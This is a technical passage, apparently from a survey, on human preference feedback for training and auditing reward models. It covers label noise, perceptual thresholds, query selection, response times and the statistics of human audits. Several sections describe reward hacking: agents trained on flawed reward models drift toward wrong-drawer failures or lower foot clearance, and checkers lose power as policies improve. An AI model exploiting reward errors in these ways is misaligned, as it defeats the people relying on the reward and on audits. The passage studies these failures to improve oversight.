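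The margin, the average amount by which a model scores the preferred reply above the rejected one, halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. The smaller model's accuracy on 8,552 test pairs fell much more slowly.

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Test pairs whose order changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

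The margin can shrink without any damage to the model's ranking. If some labels are wrong, a well-fitted Bradley–Terry model should predict probabilities closer to 50%. For a pair with only a slight preference, swapping a share s of the labels multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − 2s. Swapping 25%, which lies between Wu's two figures, would therefore halve the margin even in a model that still ranked everything correctly.

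The changes in order are more worrying. At 10% corruption, about 6% of the test pairs must have gone from matching the human label to contradicting it, while about 5% went the other way. These changes nearly cancel, so accuracy barely moves, and an auditor who looks only at accuracy would miss them all. Some of the pairs would probably change after any retraining on slightly different data.

The reward model's own scores can't reveal the label errors either. Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 replies, then scored the chosen replies with the model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the chosen replies were no better than random picks. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it chose from more replies, as they must when it always picks the reply it scores highest.

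Wu also concentrated the errors by swapping the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. In the smaller model, swapping the small-margin labels changed the order of 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as swapping half of all labels at random. Swapping the large-margin labels changed the order of 23%.

### Why close pairs matter

The walking robot suggests a reason. It earns 2 points for walking 0.1 metres per second faster for two seconds, and loses 1 point per jolt. Suppose clip A is faster by that amount but has one more jolt than clip B, so A is better by 1 point. A reward model that took off 3 points per jolt would score A 1 point lower than B, so the choice between them shows whether a jolt should count for more or less than 2 points. A pair in which one robot walks and the other has fallen over can't show this, because the walking robot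 scores higher with either penalty.

If people keep getting the close pair wrong, the model learns too large a penalty for jolts, and the agent becomes too cautious. An ordinary accuracy test may barely detect the error. If 90 of 100 test pairs are clear and 10 resemble this one, the faulty model still scores 90%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows how an average can hide this. As the share of random labels in the training data rose from 25% to 75%, accuracy on a standard set of easy chat comparisons fell only from 93% to 87%. On deliberately difficult comparisons, it fell from 68% to 55%, which is close to guessing.

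This explanation probably doesn't account for the full size of Wu's effect. If two replies are almost equal, their original labels should be close to random, and reversing random labels leaves them random. A wrong label on a clear pair should also change the model more, because it contradicts a more confident prediction. Even if all of the closest 30% of test pairs had changed order, the other 10 points would have to come from clearer pairs. Wu's methods section does not specify which scores defined the margins used to sort the training pairs. Someone should repeat the test, preferably with random answers on the close pairs instead of reversed ones, before anyone relies on the 40% figure.

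### Adjusting β for each answer

If errors follow a known pattern, a reward model can allow for them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by giving each answer its own β in the Bradley–Terry formula. A language model estimates D, the chance that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

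The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls near θ. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, an answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. Answers with a very low β have little effect on training.

The test questions came from psychology. In one well-known example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Horter and colleagues built training labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four, then trained language models on the resulting rewards. On the larger of two datasets, the original model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training with β fixed at 1 reduced this to 1.8%, while training with adjusted β values raised it to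 67.6%.

The improvement depended on how accurately the judge recognised each type of bias. For the 21 types it recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the adjusted models beat the fixed-β models by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 point. A poor judge did no further harm, which Horter and colleagues find reassuring, but the fixed-β models were already choosing the biased answer almost every time, so there was hardly any room to do worse.

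Horter and colleagues also added random errors to the judge's scores, which lowered its accuracy from 83% to 57%. On average, the resulting values of β still helped more than they hurt. However, this test only recalculated β, without training new models, and random errors are easier to handle than errors in a consistent direction. To guard against consistent errors, they used 20 examples with known answers for each bias and reversed the judge's scores where those pointed the wrong way. An auditor without known answers can't run this check.

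In robot clips, β should be lower when a difference is harder to see than its size in points would suggest, as with foot clearance. A small gap is not a reason to lower β, because the formula already gives a higher error rate for small gaps. Getting β wrong for one feature wastes answers and also distorts how the agent trades that feature against others. Suppose people see speed and foot clearance equally well, with β = 1 for both, but the analyst assumes 0.5 for clearance. If 73% of people choose the robot that lifts its feet higher, the formula gives a gap of 2 points instead of 1, and the agent learns to give up too much speed for clearance.

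Dropping suspect answers is a simpler option. Li and colleagues did this for the walker with similarity errors, giving the software the type of error and its rate. The software left out the most similar pairs, in a proportion equal to the error rate, and consistently did better than plain RIME. When given only the type of error, it kept the least similar half of the pairs, which still helped at error rates of 30 and 40%. But dropping similar pairs also discards many of the close comparisons that show how to trade one feature against another.

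### Assumed errors and real ones

Researchers chose the form of the errors in advance in all these simulations, so the results can show what a 10% error rate does to a particular training method, but not whether people err that often or on which pairs. Cheng and colleagues warn that real human mistakes may differ from the standard simulated ones, and their own small test provides some support for this. Five students with no robotics background compared clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row from only 100 answers.

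That would be surprising if 40% of the answers had been random mistakes. In the simulations, RIME did poorly on the walker with 500 answers and an error rate of 30%. The tasks differ, but perhaps many of the students' "errors" fell on pairs that hardly mattered, or the students reasonably disagreed with the experts about what makes a good backflip.

A more realistic simulated teacher would use people's measured psychometric functions, including how often they can't decide at each return gap. It would need a separate function for each feature, since equal return gaps may not be equally visible.

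## User studies of questions designed to be answerable

People can answer only so many questions, so software often picks the pair of clips whose comparison would rule out the most hypotheses about the reward. That pair may be impossible to judge. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot that could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, with each speed equally likely to be the one its owner wants. Asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would cut this range in half, but the two speeds differ by only 4%. If the 13% threshold for inexperienced viewers of moving dots applied here, the owner would correctly identify the faster reach only about 58% of the time.

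Asking about 3 and 7 metres per second also divides the range at 5, and anyone can see the difference. But this only works if the owner minds a reach that is too fast exactly as much as one that is too slow by the same amount. Most methods for asking easier questions similarly make differences easier to see but require the software to rely on more assumptions.

### A rule that gives identical clips top marks

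The rule behind the 4.9 and 5.1 example is called volume removal. For two clips, it scores a question as

1 − (p² + (1 − p)²),

where p is the chance that the person picks clip A, averaged over all the hypotheses still in play. The score peaks at one half, when p is 50%.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical clips reach this maximum. The person picks between them at random under every hypothesis, so p is 50%, but the answer reveals nothing. A perfect question gets the same score, because the person is certain to answer "A" under half the hypotheses and "B" under the other half, which also makes p 50%. In practice the rule often works, because the search for the best pair is imperfect and usually returns clips that differ. Adding an "about equal" button also stops identical clips from scoring highest.

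### Subtracting the person's own uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues use information gain instead. Let H be entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. An answer that could equally well be A or B has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has 0. If w stands for the unknown reward weights, a question is worth the uncertainty about w that its answer is expected to remove:

information gain = H(w) − H(w given the answer).

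Both sides of the following equation equal H(w) + H(answer) − H(w and answer together), so the roles can be swapped:

H(w) − H(w given the answer) = H(answer) − H(answer given w).

On the right, H(answer) is the software's uncertainty about what the person will say. H(answer given w) is the uncertainty that would remain if the software knew exactly what the person wanted, so it measures how hard the person finds the choice. A good question has a high H(answer) and a low H(answer given w).

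Suppose a jolt loses the walking robot either 1 point or 3, with equal probability, and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1. All clips last two seconds.

| Clip A compared with clip B | A's lead if a jolt loses 1 or 3 points | H(answer) | H(answer given w) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 or 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 m/s faster, one more jolt | +1 or −1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 bits |
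| 0.5 m/s faster, five more jolts | +5 or −5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 bits |
| 0.5 m/s faster, one fewer jolt | +11 or +13 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Volume removal gives the first three questions the same score. Information gain scores the third much higher, even though it presents the same trade-off as the second at five times the size. The last question is the easiest to answer, but the software can already predict the answer.

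The same quantity can also determine when the software stops asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues show that if each question carries a penalty, such as for the person's time, the software should stop once every remaining question's penalty exceeds its expected information. One penalty they tried favours pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which should make the choice easier to interpret.

"Easy" here means a large return gap under an assumed model of the person, and that model accounts for eyesight only through β. In the earlier invented example, foot clearance earned 4 points per centimetre and had a JND of 1.5 centimetres. A difference of 1.25 centimetres is worth 5 points, so the formula with β = 1 predicts 99% correct answers and the software would rate the question as excellent, but a real viewer would be right about 71% of the time. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their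 approach is only as good as its model of the person.

### The 2019 tests

In simulations of four tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, the software learned the reward faster in every task when it chose questions by information gain than when it used volume removal. Information gain also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than randomly chosen pairs. The simulated people answered according to the same formula that the software used to choose its questions, so these tests could not show what happens when the formula is wrong.

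The experiments also included people, 15 with the simulated car and tossing robot and 12 with a Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. People rated information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also said less often that they couldn't tell the clips in these questions apart, a difference that was significant for the car and the tossing robot but not for the Fetch. When shown the behaviour that scored best under each learned reward, they preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). That last test left out the Fetch because computing its best behaviour would have taken too long.

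These results show that people found the questions easier, but not that they answered more accurately, since nobody knew the right answers. Volume removal is also a weak baseline because it sometimes presents pairs that look the same, and random pairs are a stronger one. In a later user study in Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), behaviour learned from information-gain questions was 1.95 times as likely to be rated higher as behaviour learned from random ones (about 66% against 34%). The evidence for a difference was borderline (p ≈ 0.05).

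### Producing clips that differ more

A selection rule can only choose among the clips available. In ordinary training, each version of the agent starts from the previous one and behaves much like it, so there may be few pairs of clips that are easy to compare. DAPPER, the method of Kadokawa and colleagues, therefore trains a new agent from scratch whenever the reward model changes.

It also learns from the questions that people could not answer. A second network, the discriminator, estimates whether a person could choose between two agents, using earlier "can't decide" answers as examples. Each new agent then trains on a mixture:

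0.4 × learned reward + 0.6 × predicted ease of telling it from earlier agents.

After training, DAPPER asks ten questions that compare the new agent with earlier ones. With the published setting, the formula for picking those earlier agents barely favours ones that should be easy to tell apart from the new one. An agent with a predicted ease of 1 is only 0.1% more likely to be picked than one with 0, so nearly all the benefit must come from how the agents are trained.

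The answers from the five people who judged four-legged gaits were used only to set thresholds for a simulated annotator, which then answered all the questions in the main comparisons. With the largest of the three thresholds, DAPPER reached the target gait with the fewest questions. A version without the reward for distinctness needed more than three times as many, and the standard method did not reach it within 2,000. With very high thresholds, DAPPER failed too. It also performed best when the simulated annotator could distinguish every pair, so part of its advantage comes from having more varied agents, whether or not people find them easier to judge.

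In the earlier S-EPOA method, Mu and colleagues got varied clips by having the agent practise many distinct skills before anyone answered a question. The software then scores each pair as

(1 + difference in the skills' expected returns) × (1 + disagreement between reward models),

with both quantities scaled to run from 0 to 1. A pair that is middling on both scores 2.25, while one with the greatest possible disagreement and no expected difference scores 2. The method did better than its rivals on most tasks when a simulated teacher answered at random on close pairs.

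Neither approach suits an audit very well, because an auditor has to assess the agent as it is, including in cases that are hard to judge, and can't retrain it to behave more distinctly.

### Choosing clear pairs from existing clips

CLARIFY works with a fixed collection of clips, which is closer to an auditor's situation. Mu and colleagues train a network to place every clip on a kind of map. Training pushes two clips apart if people could choose between them and pulls them together if people skipped the pair. A further rule groups preferred clips together and rejected clips together, which keeps the map from collapsing when there are few answers. The software then favours pairs at distances where earlier questions were mostly clear and, from those, asks about the ones on which several reward models disagree most.

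The main tests used a simulated teacher that skipped a pair if the two clips' returns differed by less than half an average clip's return. The rival method in this table chose pairs by disagreement alone.

| Task | Clear pairs, CLARIFY | Clear pairs, rival | Final result, CLARIFY | Final result, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 76% | 32% | 78% success | 57% success |
| Hammering a nail | 63% | 13% | 27% success | 15% success |
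| Sweeping an object into a hole | 69% | 26% | 68% success | 61% success |
| Walking | 47% | 16% | return of 796 | return of 646 |

CLARIFY produced many more answerable questions, but the agents did not improve in proportion. In the sweeping task, 2.7 times as many clear pairs raised the success rate by only seven percentage points.

With real people, CLARIFY's walker reached an average return of 421 and the rival method's reached 266, compared with 830 for an agent trained on the true reward. Each of the three runs used 100 answers from the researchers, while the simulated teacher had given 200. This difference may explain some of the gap between 421 and the 796 reached with the simulated teacher, but it would still be unwise to expect a real panel to match the simulated scores.

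Mu and colleagues also tried choosing only the pairs the map marked as clearest. Success fell from 78% to 61% with the dial and from 68% to 49% with the sweeping task. They suspect the chosen pairs were too similar to one another.

### Asking which pair is easier

In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let people choose which question to answer. The person sees two pairs of clips, says which pair is easier to judge, and then names the better clip in that pair only. If the person finds the second pair easier, the software infers that its return gap is larger than the first pair's, which a plain comparison would not reveal. On standard benchmarks, Feng and colleagues report faster learning from less data, especially in classical control tasks, where the strength of a preference matters for choosing under uncertainty.

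The person has to watch four clips instead of two, so the method needs to save much effort elsewhere. It also assumes that the pair that is easier to judge has the larger difference in value. If one pair differs by a single jolt, worth 1 point, and the other by 1.25 centimetres of foot clearance, worth 5, most viewers would find the jolt easier to judge. The software would then give the jolt more weight. The inference is safer when both pairs differ in the same feature, or when people judge text or numbers and visibility doesn't affect their judgement.

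### Response time

Software can record hesitation without asking the user anything extra. Most work on the subject relies on the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. *Time will tell* (2018) describes the model as a random walk in which evidence builds up between two barriers, one for each option. The person chooses the option whose barrier the walk reaches first, and the response time is how long the walk takes to reach it.

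The walk's average speed, or drift, depends on how much better one option is. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) sets it equal to the reward difference Δ. With barriers at a and −a, and noise of one unit per second,

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aΔ)),

average decision time = (a/Δ) × tanh(aΔ).

If the decision times are ignored, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2a. A person's consistency therefore depends partly on how cautious they are. If they double the distance to the barriers, the JND halves, but decisions about equal clips take four times as long. This assumes that new evidence keeps arriving, but replaying a short clip repeats much of the same evidence.

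The next table follows from the two formulas.

| Return gap in JNDs | Correct answers | Decision time, compared with equal clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 91% |
| 2 | 90% | 73% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 44% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 23% |

As the gap grows from four to eight JNDs, accuracy hardly changes but decision time halves, so decision times help to measure large gaps. Near the threshold, decision times barely differ, so, like sliders, they are little use for testing whether people can see a small difference.

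Response times could also help to explain a 75–25 split in pooled answers. If everyone finds the pair hard, with a gap of one JND, people should decide slowly, taking 91% of the maximum time. If they disagree but have clear preferences, with a gap of four JNDs, they should take only 44%. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) builds on this idea by giving each person a separate drift. It also notes that recorded times include the time needed to take in the options, which is unrelated to preference.

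*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. The method compares response times only within a group of similar answers, such as those of a single annotator, and assumes that faster answers reflect stronger preferences. It fits a reward model to both the choices and the resulting order of return gaps. With simulated response times, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61 to 83% as much data.

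Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on real response times from MultiPref, a set of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, and found that the times were not a useful signal. One possible reason is that annotators spent much of the recorded time rating and justifying their choices. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was more useful, raising accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 points. Asking annotators whether a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414).

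Response times might be less noisy for clips of equal length than for text, because everyone watches for the same number of seconds. But a quick answer can still mean that a difference was easy to see rather than important, as with the jolt and the foot clearance.

### What easy questions leave to assumption

The software could ask only about large differences and calculate the small ones from a formula. With few features and the right formula, this is sound and can be more precise than asking about small differences directly. If people judge that 10 extra points of speed exactly offset ten extra jolts, each jolt must lose 1 point. A viewer with a JND of 3 points could misjudge the total by about 3 points, but dividing by ten jolts reduces the error to about 0.3 points per jolt. In a comparison involving one jolt, the estimate could be off by the full 3 points.

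The household robot shows how the inference can fail. Suppose its owner's ideal speed is 5.5 metres per second, and the owner minds excess speed twice as much as the same amount of slowness. A reach at 3 is 2.5 too slow, for a loss of 2.5 points, while a reach at 7 is 1.5 too fast, for a loss of 3. The owner therefore picks 3. Software that weights the two kinds of error equally infers that the ideal speed is below 5, and it makes the same error for every owner with this weighting whose ideal lies between 5 and 5.67.

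The difference between 4.9 and 5.1 is hard to see, but a question about that pair depends much less on the formula. If people could answer it, the software would be wrong only about owners whose ideal is between 5 and 5.03. Repeating the easy question won't correct the error, because this owner would keep choosing 3.

Comparisons of intermediate size can expose the problem. The same owner prefers 6 metres per second, which loses 1 point, to 4, which loses 1.5. Under the software's formula, anyone who prefers 3 to 7 must also prefer 4 to 6, so the owner's two answers are inconsistent with it. Both differences are easy to see. An auditor can check a formula by asking about the same trade-off at several sizes.

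This becomes harder with more features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and the features in any pair could interact. For example, a lean might be harmless at walking speed but dangerous at a run. An auditor can't test every pair with changes of several sizes, so they have to prioritise the combinations that would do the most harm.

Larger trade-offs may also not be easier to judge. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes that ease depends on the difference in value between the options divided by how dissimilar they are, feature by feature. Increasing a trade-off from 0.1 metres per second and one jolt to 0.5 metres per second and five jolts multiplies both quantities by five, so the question would be no easier. By contrast, under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, accuracy would rise from 73% to 99%. Both accounts are probably right about part of the difficulty. Larger differences are easier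 to see, but deciding how much speed makes up for a jolt may be just as hard.

Under the same theory, comparisons are easiest when one option is better in every respect. Software that selects questions only for ease will tend to ask these, although they reveal nothing about trade-offs. Selecting for information gain avoids them because their answers are predictable.

An audit should therefore include some close pairs and collect many answers to each. For the walking robot, whose JND is 3 points, people choose correctly about 59% of the time when the gap is 1 point. At that rate, an audit needs about 80 independent answers for a 95% chance that the majority picks the better clip. Collecting that many is practical for a few important trade-offs, but not for every pair.

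### Making small differences easier to see

Auditors can also change the display so that people can detect smaller differences. Laboratory results suggest that slow motion makes some features easier to judge and others harder. At half speed, a brief jolt lasts twice as long on the screen, and a robot whose speed wavers four times a second appears to waver twice a second, which people notice more easily. But a robot that crossed the screen at 4.8 degrees per second moves at 2.4, below the range in which people compare speeds best. Enlarging the video to twice its width would restore the original speed on the screen.

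Overlays help most when they supply information missing from the picture, as the white lines did for OpenAI's robot hand. But people may not use that information. In the van game, a quarter of the answers still didn't match the summed rewards printed beside the clips.

A plot can make agents' movements easier to compare by letting people judge lengths instead. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, which tested how well 150 people could tell plotted marks apart, cites Weber fractions of 2 to 8% for spatial and colour properties. If those fractions describe 75% accuracy, and two bars show the speeds of robots that differ by 10%, people should pick the longer bar 80% of the time with a fraction of 8% and over 99% of the time with a fraction of 2%. Inexperienced people watching the robots move would pick the faster one about 69% of the time.

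A plot's designer also decides how large a difference looks. If the axis starts at zero, bars for 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second are nearly the same length, but if it starts at 0.9, the second bar is twice as long as the first, and viewers may give speed too much weight. Scaling every bar by its worth in points would avoid arbitrary axes, but in an audit those points come from the reward model under test, so the display would bias viewers towards agreeing with it.

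Practised observers of moving dots have much lower thresholds than inexperienced people, although some of that gap may reflect who volunteers for long experiments. Training might therefore help, but it has the same problem if it uses the wrong feedback. Auditors can safely use measured speeds as feedback on "Which robot walked faster?", but if they use the reward model for feedback on "Which robot is better?", they are teaching people to repeat the model's rankings.

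## Studies of human audits and what they can establish

When people's choices in an audit differ from the reward model's ranking, either side can be wrong. Suppose people pick the better clip with probability a, the model ranks that clip higher with probability m, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability

am + (1 − a)(1 − m).

On pairs four just-noticeable differences (JNDs) apart, people are right 98.8% of the time. They would therefore agree with a perfect model on 98.8% of answers and with a model that gets a tenth of the pairs wrong on 89%, so a few dozen answers are enough to tell the two models apart. On pairs where people are right only 55% of the time, they would agree with the perfect model on 55% of answers and with the other model on 54%, and an auditor would need about 15,000 answers to tell them apart.

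### What clear pairs leave out

Most audits therefore get their evidence from pairs with clear differences, and good agreement on those is weak evidence about smaller differences. Suppose a reward model ignores foot clearance, which should be worth 4 points per centimetre and has a JND of 1.5 centimetres. If clearance never differs by more than half a centimetre between paired audit clips, the model's error is at most 2 points, and people would pick the better clip at most 59% of the time even if nothing else differed. The audit would find excellent agreement about speed and falls but would probably miss the error in clearance.

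The agent then trains on this model and learns to walk slightly faster by keeping its feet lower, reducing clearance by three centimetres. The loss is now 12 points, or two JNDs, and 90% of viewers would prefer the original gait if clearance were the only difference. The model already had this error during the audit, but it wasn't visible in any of the clips.

Training tends to favour whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that scores highly by mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes an earlier experiment in which a fixed reward model stood in for people. As an agent moved further from its starting behaviour, its score from this model first rose and then fell.

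The damage can also grow while the agent seems to be improving. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of several, using a reward model that scores camera images. Before training, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the success outscored it only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer failures were about 17% of all failures, so the 85% figure mostly reflected the other failures, which were easy to recognise.

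After training, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% of trials to 24%.

Under the usual penalty λ for changing behaviour, ideal training multiplies each outcome's share by exp(score/λ), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Here is an example with invented scores and λ = 0.5.

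| Outcome | Score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.80 | 17% | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.75 | 14% | 25% |
| Other failures | 0.20 | 69% | 41% |

The model ranks the right drawer above the wrong one, but training makes both more common and the other failures less common. Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which of three arrangements of cubes would go wrong in a stacking task. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but did not raise it in the other two.

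Anyone can see which drawer is open, so an auditor who knew to look would have caught this failure. The same arithmetic applies to differences people can't see, which watching more clips would not reveal.

A more capable agent can also make an audit less informative. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies automatic checkers that each cover one requirement of a task. One checked whether a language model had put its answer to a maths problem in the required format. Before training, 42% of answers were in that format, and the checker scored a correct answer above a failed one 92% of the time. After training, 98% were in that format, and the checker scored the correct answer higher 51% of the time, close to chance.

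The checker's quality had barely changed. It still separated correct answers from badly formatted ones almost perfectly, but nearly all the remaining failures were well-formatted wrong answers, which it was never meant to detect. If a share q of the failures satisfies the requirement, even a perfect checker scores only 1 − q/2 on this measure. Retraining the checker on the agent's latest output can then make it worse, because that output contains almost no examples of the fault. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend keeping such examples in the audit set. For the walking robot, that means keeping clips of falls after the robot has stopped falling.

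### How many judgments an audit needs

Suppose an auditor shows one pair to many people and wants to know whether they prefer the clip that the model scores higher. A one-sided test at the 5% level asks whether the result would be surprising if everyone were guessing. If the true rate of correct choices is p, the number of independent judgments needed for an 80% chance of passing the test is about

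n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The table applies this to the walking robot, whose JND is 3 points.

| Return gap | Gap in JNDs | Correct choices | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 2 | 90% | 8 |
| 3 points | 1 | 75% | 23 |
| 1.5 points | 0.5 | 63% | 84 |
| 1 point | 0.33 | 59% | about 190 |
| 0.55 points | 0.18 | 55% | about 620 |

With 23 judgments, at least 16 have to favour the same clip as the model. Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. The 190 judgments for a 1-point gap exceed the 80 given earlier because 80 only make it likely that the majority is right, and an auditor needs more to rule out guessing.

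These are minimum figures. If the auditor also wants to detect a preference for the clip that the model scores lower, they need a two-sided test, which raises the 23 judgments to 29 and the 620 to about 780. If the auditor tests 20 pairs and there is no real preference on any of them, on average one will pass a 5% test by chance. Dividing the 5% by 20 corrects for this, but raises the 23 judgments per pair to 50.

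The judgments also have to be independent. If 31 people each answer 20 times, and answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, their 620 answers give only about as much information as 210 independent ones. Recruiting more people usually helps more than asking the same people again.

Collecting more judgments averages out random noise, but it doesn't remove an error that all viewers share. Suppose clip A is better by 1 point, but the camera angle shifts the comparison 2 points in B's favour. On average, viewers then judge B to be better by 1 point, and only 41% pick A. With 23 judgments, the majority still picks A about one time in five. With 620, it almost never does, so the larger audit is wrong more often and reports its result with greater statistical confidence.

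Expertise doesn't always protect against shared errors. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experienced teachers rated educational videos. One video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase, and all 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but an automated judge detected the mistake. Another 12 teachers with the same training might well have missed it too. To find such errors, an auditor has to change the conditions, for example by using another camera angle, a different kind of expert or a direct measurement.

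### When people see no difference

Suppose 40 people compare an agent's new gait with its old one, and 22 prefer the new one. This preference is not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the gaits are equally good. The 90% confidence interval for the true share runs from 42% to 68%. A share of 68% would correspond to a gap of about 2 points, so the audit hasn't ruled out a fairly large difference.

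To support a claim of "no difference", an auditor needs an equivalence test. They first decide which differences are too small to matter, such as those that split viewers 55 to 45 or more evenly. They then test whether the true share is below 55% and whether it is above 45%. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits. When viewers are evenly split, this takes about 860 judgments for 80% power. With limits of 40% and 60%, it takes about 215.

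Even a successful equivalence test shows only that viewers have no clear preference. A 55–45 split corresponds to a difference of 0.55 points if the gaits differ in speed, but 1.1 points if they differ in foot clearance, which has a JND of 6 points. If the video hides the feet, the split will be even however many points the difference is worth. The auditor should include some pairs with a known difference in the same feature. If viewers can't rank those pairs either, the even split gives no information about the gaits.

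### Helping people choose a reward function

Some auditors read the reward function itself. This avoids the limits of eyesight, but people find it surprisingly hard to predict behaviour from a formula. The best evidence comes from the two user studies of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. With ties, the coefficient is

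(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they are opposed. X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only for the person.

Suppose the earlier driving example also includes a reckless driver who arrives safely (10 points) nine times out of ten and crashes (−50) otherwise. The average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks reckless driving above staying parked, which earns 0. Most people would rank these two the other way round. Their ranking then matches the reward's on five pairs out of six, and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

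In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 reinforcement learning practitioners pairs of reward functions for a small game in which an agent has to eat but can't do so while thirsty. The practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with videos, and chose the reward function that fitted the ranking better. With the formulas alone, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of the practitioners did no better than random choice. They succeeded 93% of the time when they also saw a coefficient measuring how closely each function's ranking matched the expert's, and 95% of the time when a plot of the two rankings was added.

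The 55% figure is imprecise because it comes from six people, and the averages suggest that each made four choices per condition. Someone who was right 75% of the time would still get two or fewer out of four about a quarter of the time. The improvement with the coefficient is harder to dismiss because it was significant even in such a small group.

However, Muslimani and colleagues used a formula as the "expert". They generated the ranking from the game's performance measure and then judged the choices by the same measure, so the coefficient included no observer error. If a real observer answered a quarter of the pairs wrongly at random, every coefficient would shrink by half on average. Two reward functions with true coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4 would then score about 0.4 and 0.2, and with few pairs an auditor could easily rank them in the wrong order.

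In the 2026 follow-up by Muslimani and colleagues, one of the researchers served as the human expert and compared 148 pairs of clips of a simulated lunar lander. Eleven practitioners saw 15 of these pairs and set the eight weights of a reward function. All eleven could see the return their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final reward functions touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (one-sided p = 0.042).

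The second group's mean and its standard error were both 0.20. With five people, that is possible only if one person's agent landed almost every time and the other four almost never did, so the comparison depends heavily on that one person. The result is still interesting because the second group could have worked out the coefficient from the returns on the screen.

After such tuning, an audit needs fresh pairs, and 15 is a small sample. If 12 of them agree with the reward, the coefficient is 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.86. The variety of the trajectories also matters. In the 2025 game, coefficients from 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200, but that game is tiny, and a walking robot can go wrong in many more ways.

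Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly. They prove that, in an idealised limit, random errors don't change which reward function is best as long as people judge every pair correctly more than half the time, even if they make more errors on similar pairs. Shared bias breaks that condition in the camera-angle example, where only 41% of viewers were right, so the method would learn their mistake.

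### Planted errors

An auditor can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Dong and colleagues did this with their 12 teachers and an automated judge that scored videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and pacing. The teachers first scored the videos themselves, then saw the judge's scores and reasons and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The researchers had replaced some of the judge's scores with ones at least two points away, and a check found that a viewer could verify 26 of these planted errors from the video.

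Counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a catch, the teachers caught 44% of the planted errors. They also objected to 10% of the judge's correct scores. With z standing for the conversion of a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve,

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13,

criterion = −(z(0.44) + z(0.10))/2 = 0.72.

The sensitivity is slightly above the JND level of 0.95, and the positive criterion means the teachers were cautious about objecting. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught 71% of the errors and objected to 29% of the correct scores. So the low catch rate came partly from caution, which an auditor can change through instructions. Part of the caution came from the researchers' cut-off, which didn't count a rating of 3 as an objection.

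Larger errors were easier to catch. The last column assumes the same 10% false alarm rate throughout.

| Size of planted error | Caught | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|
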